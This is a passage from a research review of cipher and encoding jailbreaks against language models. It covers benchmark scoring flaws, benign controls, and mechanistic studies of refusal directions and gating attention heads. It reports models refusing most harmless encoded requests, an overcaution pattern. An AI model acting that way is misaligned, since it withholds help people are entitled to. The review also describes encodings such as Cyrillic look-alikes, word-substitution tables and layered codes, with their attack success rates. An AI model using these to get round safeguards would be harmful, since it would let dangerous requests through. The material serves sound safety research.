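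The main detector in these original probes records a vulnerability when the reply contains an exact decoding, and a pass when it doesn't. A model that decodes a harmful request and then refuses it would therefore fail, while a model too weak to read the code would pass. This scoring makes some sense for slurs, where repeating the text may itself be the harm, but it is weak evidence of whether a model will carry out a request.

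garak also has newer probes that test whether a model acts on the encoded instruction. They seem to be off by default. Their default detector looks for known refusal phrases and records a vulnerability if it finds none, so it has the same weakness as keyword matching. The encodings on garak's list are mostly published ones, such as Base64 and Morse code, and do not include private decoding tables or byte reversal.

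Microsoft's testing toolkit, PyRIT, imitates garak's original probes. According to Microsoft's source code, it too scores whether the model decoded and repeated the text. It also sends each text unencoded as a control.

### When refusing everything looks safe

Attack studies rarely include the benign control. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and in two benchmarks of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Only Handa and colleagues sent a set of harmless requests through an encoding and reported false alarms. Wei and colleagues tried a single harmless prompt with each attack and noted in passing that one model sometimes refused it.

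In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published their own test, which included the control. They used all 200 JailbreakBench requests and four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The encoding replaced 21 Latin letters with near-identical Cyrillic letters. This substitution cipher is unusual because people can easily read the encoded text, and the prompt names the encoding without supplying a table.

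The main measure is the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. The gap is 100 points when the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and zero when it refuses both equally often.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
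| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

Llama refused 99% of the harmless encoded requests, so its refusals showed no sensitivity to harm. Under the encoding, Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose even more. A test with only harmful encoded requests would make all four models look safe, with Llama the safest, and would suggest that Mistral had become much safer under the encoding.

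The four models' refusal rates for harmful encoded requests differed by at most 8 points, only slightly more than one would expect from identical models, while their rates for harmless encoded requests differed by as much as 69 points. Difficulty decoding the requests doesn't explain these refusals, because in a separate test the models decoded 88% to 98% of the harmful requests. Each model decoded the harmless requests about as well as the harmful ones, except Tülu, whose rate was 10 points lower.

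An encoded prompt has changed letters and an added announcement that the request is encoded. To separate the two effects, the researchers also sent plain requests with the same announcement. The announcement alone reduced Llama's harm gap from 83 points to 16, because the model then refused 83% of the harmless requests. Changing the letters removed the rest of the gap. For Qwen, the announcement reduced the gap by only 2 points, and changing the letters reduced it by another 25. A decoding-table prompt contains both a table and instructions, so a test of one should also include plain requests with the same table and instructions.

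Not every encoding removes the gap between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. When requests were written in bold mathematical letters instead, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, and Qwen refused 86% and 9%. Mistral could not read these letters and refused every request.

The control also revealed a change during training that the usual score did not show. Tülu's developers released versions of the model from three stages of training. Between the first and last stages, refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance and at most suggests a slight loss of safety. Over the same period, the encoded harm gap grew from 20 to 46 points because the model refused fewer harmless requests.

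Zhang and colleagues made a mistake of this kind. In an earlier analysis without plain requests, they saw refusals of harmless encoded requests fall and concluded that later training was repairing the model's response to encodings. When they added plain requests, they found that the model had become less likely to refuse harmless requests in any form, with refusals falling from 45% at the first stage to 16% at the last. The harm gap for plain requests had grown by 25 points, about as much as the gap for encoded requests, so the difference between the two gaps was roughly unchanged and they withdrew the claim.

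Their refusal rates may overstate how cautious the models were, because the judge, GPT-5 mini, was told to count an answer as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. When two other models checked a sample, they labelled 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as repetition or irrelevance. Schwarz's stricter definition of a refusal would exclude such answers. Leaving out answers that only repeated the codes barely changed the harm gaps for the Cyrillic encoding, but this check doesn't remove irrelevant answers.

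The researchers left out attack success rates because their judge flagged 61% to 70% of the answers to harmless plain requests as harmful. They list twelve faults in their own methods, six of which made models look safer than they were. They suggest this pattern arises because a broken test tends to show that no attack succeeded, and that result gives nobody a reason to look for a bug.

The researchers also withdrew an analysis of the models' internal activations because it tested a probe on encoded versions of the same 200 requests used to train it. The probe, a simple classifier, had been trained on those activations to separate harmful from harmless plain requests. It also separated the encoded versions almost perfectly in all four models, which suggested that the models still represented the harm but failed to act on it. However, the probe could have done this by recognising individual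 requests.

The probe's score fell to between 0.62 and 0.81 on encoded requests it had not seen, lower than its score on unseen plain requests. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the encoding weakens a model's internal representation of harm or leaves it intact but unused.

The study covers small models and relies mainly on one encoding, and its researchers set their thresholds on the same 200 requests they used for their reported results. They object to a score that does not distinguish between refusing all encoded text and recognising a harmful request. They do not claim that refusing all such text is wrong, and an operator might reasonably accept it, since few people have an honest reason to write English in Cyrillic letters.

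Handa and colleagues built their benign control differently, by rewording their 50 harmful requests to be harmless while keeping the alarming words. For example, they asked how to neutralise a poison instead of how to use one. They sent the reworded requests in five encodings and reported how many answers the judge wrongly flagged. GPT-5 did best and answered the harmless requests correctly. The worst result was for gpt-oss-20b with letters replaced by grid coordinates, where the judge wrongly flagged 40% of answers. When the researchers read those answers, they found that the judge had misinterpreted remarks about not giving harmful instructions.

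That 40% also casts doubt on the model's attack success rate, which Handa and colleagues reported as 48% for harmful requests in the same encoding. Zhang and colleagues understand both figures to come from the same safe-or-unsafe judge. If so, the judge flagged 24 of 50 answers to harmful requests as unsafe and 20 of 50 answers to harmless ones, so most of the reported successes could be false alarms.

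## Why would a model decode a harmful request and then answer it?

False alarms and partial decoding probably don't explain every successful jailbreak. In Handa and colleagues' word-substitution test, GPT-4o correctly decoded requests that it had not helped with in plain language and gave unsafe answers to them, so its safeguards must not have carried over to the encoded versions.

There are four main explanations for such a failure.

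| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Safety training included no requests in this form | Refusals become rarer as requests look less like the training examples |
| Early check | The system looks for harm before it has recovered the meaning | Signs of harm appear, but too late to trigger a refusal |
| Puzzle framing | The prompt makes finishing a task the goal | The same code gets different treatment when the prompt describes the task differently |
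| Unrecognised harm | The model handles the text as symbols and never registers what it asks for | Signs of harm never appear, and harmful and harmless requests get the same treatment |

Mismatched generalisation is a claim about training, while the other explanations describe what happens as a model processes a prompt. More than one explanation can therefore apply to the same failure.

A safety check might run before the request is decoded. It could be a separate filter that inspects the codes before the model decodes them, which is how Schwarz explains the risk of encoded prompts. Or the part of the model that triggers refusals might act before later parts have recovered the request's meaning.

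### What safety training leaves out

Wei and colleagues could only argue indirectly for mismatched generalisation. They had to infer that safety training left out Base64, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data.

Their best evidence comes from Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seems to have trained to refuse harmful role play. None of the role-play jailbreaks worked on it, including some that worked on GPT-4, and it refused even a harmless test request placed inside a role-play prompt. But it gave on-topic answers to 38% of 32 harmful requests in a Base64 jailbreak. The training had apparently taught Claude to refuse role-play prompts, which didn't help it refuse harmful requests in Base64.

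The same experiment shows that the mismatch was only partial. GPT-4 refused 66% of the Base64 requests and Claude refused 56%, although Wei and colleagues describe models as answering such prompts "without safety considerations". Some of these refusals may have been reactions to the strange format, but the others suggest that safety training carried over to some encoded text.

An unfamiliar input also had little effect by itself. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 9% of requests and Claude to none, compared with 3% and none when the request was in plain language. The higher rates came from prompts that also asked for an encoded reply. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening of a reply influences whether the rest becomes a refusal, an effect unrelated to reading the request.

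Wei and colleagues attribute effects of this kind to "competing objectives", an idea they developed mainly for jailbreaks without codes. Developers train a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and they penalise it for refusing harmless ones. A prompt can make these aims conflict. Once a model has begun a helpful reply, its pretraining also favours continuing over abruptly changing course. The idea fits decoding well because decoding a text is a harmless instruction, and a model that has carried it out is already in the middle of a helpful reply.

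### One sentence, two descriptions

If competing objectives matter, the way a prompt describes the decoding task should affect what the model does with the decoded text. Schwarz's wheat-beer test compared two such descriptions. The encoded sentence was an instruction to tell the user about the drink's risks. One version of the prompt presented it as a riddle, and the other as code to analyse. In both versions, the task was only to decode it. Each model received each version 100 times, each time in a new session.

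| Model | Riddle: decoded | Riddle: went beyond decoding | 95% interval | Code analysis: went beyond decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 100% | 35% | 26.4% to 44.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 24% | 16.7% to 33.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 8% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 0% |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. The Wilson interval for 0 of 100 reaches only 3.7%, below the lower end of even Gemini's interval for the riddle. In 8 of DeepSeek's 100 riddle trials, the reply also showed signs of the model giving itself permission to go beyond the task.

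Schwarz concludes that the description of the task influences whether a model treats decoded text as an instruction. In the code-analysis trials, the models treated the decoded sentence as something to report, while in some riddle trials they acted on it. This supports the puzzle-framing explanation, but only for a harmless sentence, which the models had no reason to refuse and never did. The test can't show whether a riddle would also weaken a refusal.

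It also lacks a neutral description for comparison, so the riddle may have made the models more likely to go further, or the code analysis may have made them less likely to. All 600 trials used the same sentence, a command. A statement of fact would have given the models nothing to carry out.

A description can also make a model more cautious, as merely announcing an encoding did with Llama 3.1 8B. In two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the announcement and its instructions did more than the changed letters to stop refusals from depending on whether a request was harmful. In a third, the letters did more. Puzzle framing therefore affects refusals, but whether it makes a model more or less cautious depends on the model and the wording.

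### Looking inside a model

Behaviour alone can't distinguish an early check from unrecognised harm, because the model fails to refuse in both cases. Researchers have therefore looked at activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its reply.

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer adds to each number. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, has 1,152 attention heads.

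A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations contain information that differs between the two groups. That doesn't prove the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers can run the model on two prompts, copy the activations of one attention head from the first run into the second, and check whether the result changes.

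Probes often rely on a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages:

direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction depends only on the first number. A new request with activations (4, 3) scores 4 on it, which is closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1. Researchers can remove the direction by setting the first number to zero, or strengthen it by adding to that number.

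In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in its activations whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

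The result influenced much of the later research, but it did not establish what the direction represented. Models normally refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either harm or refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that chat software adds after the request. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the end of the prompt, by whether the model went on to refuse.

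They then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This question separates the effects of the two directions because "No" also expresses refusal, so strengthening refusal should produce "No" and strengthening harmfulness should produce "Certainly".

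The refusal direction may represent a decision to decline or just the wording of a refusal. In a discussion below their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accepted that it may have only the shallower effect of producing refusal words.

### Does the sign of harm survive a jailbreak?

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal without hiding the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. *HARC* (2026) hypothesizes a similar explanation for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, based on evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers.

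Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced the effect to individual attention heads in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Successful jailbreaks suppressed some heads, mostly in the earliest layers, while others in the middle layers stayed active. The researchers checked that the suppression mattered by weakening the early heads directly while giving the models ordinary harmful requests. Weakening eight of them in Llama 3 raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95%, while weakening 21 randomly chosen heads raised it to only 4%.

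Under attack, the average strength of the signal in the middle layers fell to 56% of its normal level in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Yin and colleagues call the remaining signal a harmful feature, but they measured it along Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which Zhao and colleagues had shown to be distinct from harmfulness.

Their findings don't transfer easily to encoded requests. The jailbreaks they studied rewrite a request or surround it with other text but leave it in readable language, so a head that responds to dangerous words can still detect them. In an encoded request, those words are absent until the model decodes them.

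The evidence is mixed even for readable jailbreaks. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites work by Ball and colleagues in which effective jailbreaks suppressed the representation of harm. It also cites a study by Karne, who found that guard models and monitors of internal activations flagged refused requests up to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes this to explicit wording, which makes harm easier to detect and refusal more likely. If so, a model's activations tend to show harm less clearly for the requests it answers.

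Encodings have received less attention. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) applied a harm probe to several kinds of jailbreak. The harm signal persisted when a prompt used role play or changed the tense of the request, but collapsed for Base64, Morse code and reversed text that the models could not decode. The test was exploratory and covered three model sizes, and the collapse did not lessen steadily with size.

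That collapse is unsurprising, since a model that can't decode a request can't identify what is being requested. A model that decodes a harmful request and then answers it is harder to explain.

### A cipher and the trigger for refusal

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) comes closest to that case. It tested a substitution cipher on three small models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

Frank first studied how the models refuse plain requests. In each model, an attention head partway through the layers, which Frank calls a gate, appeared to set off the refusal, and later heads strengthened the signal. Disabling the gate weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi, and two of three in Gemma.

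The gate is a trigger within a larger system and does not control refusal by itself. Human raters found that Phi still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests when Frank intervened on the gate alone. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33.

Frank then encoded the requests with a random one-to-one mapping of letters. The models had to infer the mapping from examples in the prompt. Phi and Gemma each received 120 harmful requests. Qwen received 120 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, so its results concern censorship more than safety.

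In each model, a direction that separated sensitive prompts from harmless ones supplied a detection score.

| Model | Score in plain text | Score in cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Phi-4-mini | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

These percentages are easy to misread because a score of zero doesn't mean an absence of sensitive content. Harmless plain prompts averaged 110.5 in Qwen. The sensitive questions scored about 32 points above that in plain text and 62 points below it in cipher. This suggests that the encoded text differed from both kinds of plain prompt, and the 66% can't be the share of detection that the cipher removed.

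The gate also lost most of its influence under the cipher. Frank swapped the gate's activations between sensitive and harmless prompts and measured how much the detection signal changed. For sensitive prompts, the change was about 99% smaller with the cipher than without it in Phi and Gemma, and 70% smaller in Qwen.

The timing in Phi is the most suggestive evidence for the early-check explanation. At the gate's layer, the encoded harmful requests scored about the same as harmless ones, but from about layer 24 to layer 29 they scored higher. A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so the gate could not have used any sign of harm that emerged in those later layers.

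Frank next tried to restore the refusals by replacing the gate's activation at the last token of the prompt, as Phi processed an encoded request, with the activation from the plain version of the same request. By an automated count, Phi refused in 58 of 120 trials, compared with none under the cipher alone. The later parts of the model could evidently still produce a refusal when they received the activation from the plain request.

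The repair did not work in Qwen. An automated count found no refusals in 120 trials, even when Frank replaced the activations of ten heads. But the same method had found only 9 refusals when the questions were in plain text, so there was little to restore. Two human raters counted 22 and 44 refusals among those plain-text replies, so the automated count also missed many.

A simpler possible explanation for Phi's 58 refusals is that the intervention caused them regardless of what the request said. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse a question about yoga by adding the right activations. Inserting the gate's activation from a harmless plain request would be a useful comparison. If that produced few refusals, the 58 would be better evidence that the cipher had kept information about harm from reaching the gate.

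Under the cipher, the models mostly tried to decode the text or solve it as a puzzle, so their failure to refuse didn't mean they complied. Frank's experiment is about why refusal didn't start, but it provides little evidence on why a model would go on to give harmful help.

### Did the models read the cipher?

The late rise that Frank observed in Phi could mean that the model had recovered the meaning of the request. Frank also allows that it could be a by-product of processing a cipher. Frank compared the encoded requests with harmless prompts in plain text, so an encoded harmless prompt might have produced the same rise.

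Work on guard models, which are classifiers built to inspect prompts, shows that probes can easily mislead here. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a guard that lets an encoded request through has failed to read it or has read it but failed to act on it. They trained probes on the activations of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as the guards processed plain requests, then applied the same probes to requests in 19 encodings.

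An ordinary significance test suggested that Llama Guard represented harm in 17 of the 19 encodings and WildGuard in 12. But harmful and harmless requests in the benchmark differ in length, and the encodings preserve this difference, so a probe can partly separate the two groups by length alone. Controlling for length reduced the counts to 6 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. Further checks, including a test on requests that the probe had not seen in training, reduced them to 3 and 4.

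The most striking early result was one of those that disappeared. For one Caesar cipher, a probe appeared to show Llama Guard recognising harm in 77% of requests, though it blocked none of them. Llama Guard's base model, Llama 3.1 8B, could not decode that cipher even once, so the probe had almost certainly picked up something other than meaning. Zhang and colleagues warn that in this kind of experiment, a high probe reading with no blocking could be either a false positive or the most publishable finding.

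One failure to act held up under the checks, and it occurred when invisible characters separated the letters of a request. The probes indicated that Llama Guard had represented the harm but let the request through in about 8 of 100 cases, and WildGuard in about 7. The experiment doesn't show that the guards could have used this information in their verdicts. Both guards also retained a measurable sign of harm when the words of a request were in reverse order, but each word was still intact and readable.

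Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any true cipher, and the researchers could not establish whether either guard had decoded the text. They record these cases as unmeasured because the harm could be represented in a form that a linear probe misses.

The study also suggests a simple reason for Frank's results. Llama 3.1 8B could not decode 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral 7B, the basis of WildGuard, could not decode 14. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B are smaller than both and had to work out their cipher from examples. If they mostly failed to decode it, that alone would explain the fall in their detection scores.

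### Which explanations survive

Failure to recognise harm is a good explanation for why many small models answer encoded harmful requests, but it can't explain every case. When requests were written in Cyrillic look-alike letters, Qwen2.5 7B refused far more of the harmful ones than the harmless ones, so it must have detected a difference. GPT-5 gave no unsafe answers in Base64, yet it answered Handa and colleagues' harmless encoded requests correctly. Models can therefore recognise harm in encoded requests, at least in encodings they read well.

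A model can't give specific, relevant help with a harmful request unless it has understood the subject, if only from part of the text. But it may not have connected that subject with harm.

The early-check explanation has the most direct support, but only from one small model, Phi, and one cipher. It is stronger for separate filters, because a filter that can't decode a text has to judge it by its appearance, whatever the model behind it can do. Inside a model, the explanation also has to account for what happens after the reply begins. If a model writes out NAME A RIVER before answering, it then processes those words as ordinary text through all its layers, including the early ones. A model that wrote out a harmful request should therefore get a second chance to detect the harm.

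The model may not use that chance. Zhao and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests much less often when the markers at the end of the prompt were missing, which suggests that refusal often forms there, before the first word of the reply. Frank also intervened at the end of the prompt when trying to restore refusals. Neither result shows how a model responds to a harmful request it has just written out. This gap matters most for reasoning models, which often decode text step by step before they answer.

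Puzzle framing could explain why a model doesn't refuse after decoding a harmful request. If a prompt presents decoding and answering as a single task, a model that has written out the request has already completed part of a helpful reply. In Schwarz's riddle, models sometimes continue this way after decoding a harmless sentence. An equivalent test would give a model matched harmful and harmless requests under both descriptions, and count refusals only when the model had decoded the request correctly.

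Mismatched generalisation is compatible with all of this. If safety training had used only plain words, one would expect either a refusal mechanism that responds to plain words but not to codes, or a model that has learned to refuse questions but not to interrupt a puzzle. The idea therefore explains why developers would leave such gaps, but not which gap a given jailbreak uses. Training on encoded examples can test it, but the result depends on what the model learns from those examples. Claude v1.3 refused harmless role play, which shows that a model can learn to reject a format without learning to recognise harm in it.

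## Are more capable models more or less vulnerable?

To help with an encoded request, a model has to read it and then be willing to answer. More capable models tend to read codes better, while developers try to make each new model refuse harmful requests more reliably, so the two changes pull in opposite directions. Roughly,

chance of success = chance of decoding × chance of complying once decoded

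where success means success for the attacker. Three invented models show how the product can move.

| Invented model | Chance of decoding | Chance of complying once decoded | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Middling | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The middling models are more vulnerable than both the weak and the strong ones, so whether capability appears to increase or reduce vulnerability depends on which models are compared.

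The risk rises whenever decoding improves by a larger factor than compliance falls. From the weak model to the middling one, decoding improves ninefold and compliance falls by less than half. But decoding can't exceed 100%, so once a model reads a code reliably, only a change in compliance can change the risk from that code by much. The best models of 2026 already read unfamiliar letter codes reliably, at least for single words. Their decoding rate would still be low for a code that they find hard.

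The product is an approximation because a model sometimes complies after decoding only part of a request. If d is the chance of a correct decoding, c the chance of complying after one, and u the chance of complying without one, then

chance of success = d × c + (1 − d) × u

The last term is small for a model that decodes nearly everything. For a weak decoder, it can be most of the total.

Yuan and colleagues' 2023 results seem to fall on the rising part of the curve, where more capable models are more vulnerable. When requests were written as ASCII codes, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies about three times as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was much worse at holding a conversation in code.

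### Do better decoders give more unsafe answers?

Handa and colleagues argue that, as a general rule, larger models decode more, which makes attacks with many encodings more successful, and that better decoders are more vulnerable to complex encodings. Their own results can be used to test this. The table shows how six models responded to 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, first in plain language and then in the word-substitution code, which comes with a decoding table for whole words.

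| Model | Plain: unsafe | Code: decoded | Code: unsafe | Code: unsafe among decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 90% | 88% | 87% to 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 82% | 54% | 44% to 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 92% | 66% | 63% to 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 40% | 39% to 41% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 100% | 26% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |

The last column gives a range where the published totals leave the exact rate open.

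The best decoder, gpt-oss-20b, gave fewer unsafe answers than any model except GPT-5. Across all six models, the correlation between decode success and attack success is 0.50, on a scale where 1 is a perfect rising relationship and −1 a perfect falling one. Excluding GPT-5 changes the correlation to −0.56. Six models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

Five of the six models decoded at least 82% of the requests, so most of the variation in their unsafe answers must come from the second factor. Some of that variation is unrelated to the code. Llama 3.1 70B gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the plain requests, and encoding them raised that rate by only 6 points, compared with 40 points for GPT-4o.

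One encoding may not be representative, so it helps to average over all nine in the study. Handa and colleagues also ran four of the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

| Model | AdvBench: decoded | AdvBench: unsafe | JailbreakBench: decoded | JailbreakBench: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 33% | 9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 26% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 29% | 33% |
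| GPT-4o | 67% | 26% | 62% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61% | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 0.4% | not tested | not tested |

On JailbreakBench, GPT-4o was by far the best decoder and gave the most unsafe answers, as the rule predicts. On AdvBench, it decoded more than twice as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash or either Llama model but did not give unsafe answers more often than they did. The two Llama models are the best pair for judging the effect of size because they share a developer and a generation. The larger gave more unsafe answers than the smaller in two of the nine encodings on AdvBench and six of the nine on JailbreakBench.

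Handa and colleagues also observe that when two models decode about equally well, the bigger one tends to be safer. This concerns the second factor and fits poorly with their general rule. Their example is the word-substitution code, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 40% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 66%. On JailbreakBench the order was reversed, with 77% for GPT-4o and 51% for Gemini, and the gap in decoding (98% against 86%) is too small to explain this.

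The rule fits better if vulnerability means the increase in unsafe answers over plain requests. On AdvBench, the average encoding reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 33 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 22 points for Llama 3.1 70B, and raised it by 24 points for Gemini, 26 for GPT-4o and 37 for gpt-oss-20b. Except with GPT-5, an encoding tended to help the attacker when the model could read it and hinder the attacker when it could not. The figure for gpt-oss-20b is probably too high because the judge marked some safe answers as unsafe.

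### When a refusal looks like a failure to decode

GPT-5 was the newest and most capable model in the study, yet it had the lowest score in the word-substitution code, at 58%, which was 32 points below Llama 3.1 8B. Its score for requests with each word spelled backwards was even lower, at 38%.

Tests with combined encodings suggest that GPT-5 could read both the word-substitution code and backwards spelling. Handa and colleagues added a second encoding to the word-substitution code in twelve different ways, and GPT-5 decoded between 72% and 82% of the requests each time, including 72% when the second encoding was backwards spelling. If GPT-5 couldn't undo either step separately, it should not have done better when it had to undo both.

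A likelier explanation is that GPT-5 sometimes decoded a request, recognised it as harmful, and refused without writing it out. The researchers could count only what the model wrote, so

measured decode success = chance of decoding × chance of writing the text out

If GPT-5 decoded 98% of the requests and wrote out 59% of those, it would score 58%. GPT-5 also answered harmless requests correctly in the same encodings, which would be very unlikely if it had failed to decode two in five. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers left GPT-5 out of their test of decoding harmless sentences to save money, and they don't report how many of its low scores involved refusals. Chance could also explain part of the gap, but not much of the one between 38% and 72%.

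This makes a cautious model look like a poor decoder. The model then scores low on both measures, which creates a correlation between decoding and vulnerability where there may be none. If GPT-5's true decode success rate in the word-substitution code was 98%, the correlation across the six models is about −0.6 instead of 0.50.

The same problem affects the conditional compliance rate. If a model decodes all 100 requests, complies with 10 and refuses 50 without showing the decoded text, researchers will record 50 decodings and a conditional rate of 20%, twice the true rate of 10%. The benign control gives a better estimate of what the model can decode, because harmless text gives no cause for refusal.

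### Combined encodings

The strongest evidence for Handa and colleagues' claim comes from these combinations. A model that can barely follow one rule will fail at two, while a model that decodes better can follow both. The highest rate of unsafe answers on AdvBench changed as follows.

| Model | Highest rate, one encoding | Highest rate, two encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 46% |
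| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 8% |

The rate rose for the three models that could still decode the requests and fell for the three that could not. GPT-4o's rate rose because it complied more often with requests it had decoded. That compliance roughly doubled, from about 40% to between 76% and 85%, even though its decode success was slightly lower in the worst combination, at 92%, than with the word-substitution code alone.

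The result did not carry over to JailbreakBench, where GPT-4o's highest success rate was 77% with one encoding and 74% with two. The highest rate also fell in the other three models tested, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial. This doesn't refute the AdvBench finding, because an attack that already succeeds on 77% of requests has less room to improve, but the evidence for the doubling in GPT-4o is limited to 50 requests.

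Handa and colleagues interpret GPT-5's 8% rate of unsafe answers as a sign that better reasoning makes more complex attacks possible. That rate is four unsafe answers out of 50, with a 95% Wilson interval from 3.2% to 18.8%, and it is the highest of twelve results. Across all twelve combinations, GPT-5 gave 14 unsafe answers to 600 requests, or 2.3%, compared with 2 out of 450 for single encodings. The increase is probably real, because the same judge flagged almost nothing in the single encodings. Even so, the most capable model in the study was also the least vulnerable, by a wide margin, to both single and combined encodings.

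### Ability or effort?

Other research supports parts of the case that capability increases risk. Huang and colleagues (ICLR 2025), who taught models made-up codes within the prompt, reported that the resulting jailbreaks worked better on more capable models. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that recent models can learn a new substitution from the prompt alone, which older models could not do. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), more capable models also lose less answer quality under a cipher, partly because they decode better, which makes them more useful to an attacker who succeeds.

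The pattern also appears in attacks that don't use codes. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested an attack that inserts text into a model's reasoning, and the smallest model in each family resisted it best. This was partly because the inserted text distracted the smallest models least, so the result isn't evidence that they were better at recognising harm.

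None of this shows that the second factor has to get worse as models improve. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes gains in robustness to "effort and investment, not model capability". The supporting example holds capability fixed. Testers needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on a narrow set of biological requests, which the developer had concentrated on, and about ten minutes to jailbreak it on other harmful subjects.

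Results for encoded requests are similarly uneven. When Handa and colleagues sorted 50 AdvBench requests into 14 subjects, adult content was the second most vulnerable subject for GPT-4o but among the most secure for Gemini 1.5 Flash. They guess that the two developers used very different safety data. Each subject has only three or four requests, so the exact order means little.

### Current models

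GPT-5 is more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that on its jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. It also reports that Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

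GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model from the same generation, helps to separate the effect of ability from that of training. It scored only 44.66% on ExploitBench, well below GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than Sol did, however many attempts the attacker had. Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙, 2026), in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, relays both results from OpenAI's safety report. Astra also improved on earlier models in this kind of test. Both newer models were harder to jailbreak than Sol, although Astra was better than Sol at exploits and Luna was worse, which suggests that newer safety training is the cause.

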